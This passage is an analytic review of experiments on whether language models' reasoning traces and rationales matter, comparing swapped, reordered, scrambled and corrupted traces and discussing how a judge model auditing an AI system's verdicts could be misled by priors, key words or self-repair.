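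The maze result is harder to dismiss, because irrelevant logs raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on consistency. When they swapped only a small share of the logs, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because a longer maths problem needs more calculations in sequence, whereas an unfamiliar type of maze has a different layout on a grid of the same size.

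Neither experiment shows that ordinary models ignore what their traces mean. Swapped traces have no connection to their problems, so a model trained on them has to find the answer some other way. The results for the maths model trained only on correct traces are more relevant to an auditor. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, and the mistake could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

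Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which they had mixed up all the words and symbols in the first part and left the rest intact. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences barely lowered accuracy, even on problems longer than any in training. The traces were clearly useful even though none of them was valid. With 30% scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times the score of the model trained on answers alone.

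### Step order and step content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared the effects of disrupting the order of reasoning steps and corrupting their content. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces and tested it on four sets of maths problems. They reordered or replaced steps within the traces but left the final solution after each trace intact.

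| Traces used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Leading to wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper's own table gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Some wrong numbers in the traces did little harm, but replacing every digit reduced accuracy to 2.7%. Putting the steps in random order removed most of the benefit. More than 92% of the answers from the model trained on reordered steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

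The maze experiment and the experiment with steps from other problems altered the traces differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Valmeekam and colleagues moved each log as a whole, so it still made sense as the solution of some maze, whereas Li and colleagues assembled traces from unrelated steps that made sense for no problem. Li and colleagues also started from a model that could already reason, so bad examples could damage an existing skill.

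These results concern what a model learns to write. *CRoS* (2026) uses step order in training in another way. It shuffles the steps of a model's trace into random orders, and a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the final answer is after the original steps and after the shuffled ones. The comparison serves as a training reward. If a trace works equally well in any order, the two likelihoods will be the same.

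### Scrambling a finished text

Order matters much less when a model only has to read a finished trace. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a rationale for a multiple-choice question, then gave the rationale to a reader model to choose the answer. In some set-ups, the reader was a different model from the writer. This is close to a judge test, except that the prompt presented the rationale as the reader's own earlier response, and the score counted correct answers, whether or not the writer had chosen them.

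The following results come from one pairing of writer and reader, on 1,500 questions from a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro.

| Rationale | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 100% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 98% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% | 83% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 57% |

The same pattern held in all eight pairings, but scrambled words helped less on harder maths problems. In one pairing, accuracy on competition-style problems was 7.3% with no rationale, 28.3% with scrambled words and 76.7% with the intact text, so the scrambled words produced only about 30% of the intact text's gain.

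Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, scrambled models' own reasoning traces and then had the models answer immediately. They reordered lines, words, or tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes).

| Trace | Maths: OLMo | Maths: GPT-OSS | Maths: DeepSeek | Code: OLMo | Code: GPT-OSS | Code: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
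| Lines reordered | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| Words reordered | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 0.3% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Tokens reordered | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 20.8% |
| None | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 0.0% |

In Chen and colleagues' figures, reordering lines lowers scores by less than half a point in maths but by up to 9.6 points in code. They write, incorrectly, that the loss is less than half a point in every subject they tested. OLMo's trace for a programming problem was worse than no trace when its words were reordered.

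The maths traces also tend to state their answers outright, which makes the answers easy to find even after scrambling. One trace, about number bases, states its answer of 70 seven times, and reordering does not hide it. When the researchers blanked out the correct answer wherever it appeared, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Inserting the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times for every mention of the true answer did not change its accuracy on intact traces, so it was not simply picking the most common answer.

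A model's confidence may be as insensitive to the order of reasoning steps as its answers are. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) examines a method that generates several answers and keeps the one in which the model is most confident. The method chose about as accurately after the researchers shuffled the reasoning steps or cut off the last few. Scrambling a rationale could therefore also have little effect on the probability a judge model assigns to its verdict.

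### Key words as a third explanation

A judge that recovers the housing family's refusal from a scrambled explanation may have relied on the prior or pieced the argument back together. It may also have used the rationale only as a list of key words, without following what it says about them. "Assets", "ceiling" and "$130,000" are still in the text, and they point to the part of the file that settles the case. The judge can compare the two figures there and answer "not allowed".

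Wang and Wei's results are the best evidence for this possibility. Their reader did about 20 points better with scrambled words than with nothing, so its prior cannot account for the whole score. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic added almost nothing. The useful words were therefore specific to the rationale. The reader also did not need to be told the answer, since deleting sentences that stated it made little or no difference. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the reader chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time, so it was doing more than matching words to options.

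Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit comes from a rationale's words and from short groups of neighbouring words. Their results show that a reader can do without most of the order in a text, but not that it treats the text as a mere list of words, because a short group such as "assets exceed limit" is already a small piece of argument.

The judge may instead be rebuilding the scrambled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word had its inner letters scrambled, and could answer questions about them. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that even GPT-2 could infer the order of a set of words and then predict the next word with little loss of accuracy. A stronger judge could presumably do the same with a 25-word housing explanation.

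How much order matters also depends on the task. *Out of Order* (2020) tested classifiers on a standard collection of language tasks. Word order had little effect on most of the classifiers, but accuracy fell to about chance on a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) also found that some tasks depend far more on sentence structure than others. A judge that performs well on scrambled refusals might therefore fail on explanations that depend on an exception or a condition.

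Scrambling is therefore the weakest of the three substitutes. An opposite rationale, or one from a donor with the other verdict, gives the judge reasons for a different verdict, and the follow rate measures how often the judge adopts it. Scrambled text supports no new verdict. If recovery stays high, the judge may have used its prior, the key words or a rebuilt argument, and a run without the rationale can rule out only the prior.

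Pairs of sentences that use the same words to make opposite claims are more informative. "The assets exceeded the limit" supports a refusal, and "The limit exceeded the assets" supports admission. A judge that relies only on key words cannot tell them apart. The tester can give the judge each intact sentence without the file and ask which verdict the sentence's author reached. If the judge answers correctly both times, it can use word order, though it may not do so when it also has the file.

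### Repair and the judge's own ability

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the text it was given, particularly if the model could reason before answering. When Chen and colleagues also removed the traces, DeepSeek solved none of the maths problems if it had to answer at once, but 46.3% if it could write freely first. A judge that reasons before it answers may likewise work out the verdict from the file. The run without a rationale should therefore allow the judge as much reasoning as the other runs do, or it will understate the prior.

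A capable model can also recover from a bad trace. Von Recum and colleagues had some models continue altered traces that other models had begun. The smallest model recovered on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own traces, and on 67.1% when continuing those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when continuing the smallest model's traces. Recovery depended mostly on the model that continued the trace and very little on the model that had begun it.

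That kind of repair can be a problem for an auditor. In these experiments, each question has one right answer, so a model that corrects the text is marked correct. But if an AI system admitted the housing family because it misread $130,000 as $30,000, a judge that corrects the error fails to recover the system's verdict, even though it read the rationale more closely than a judge that simply agreed.
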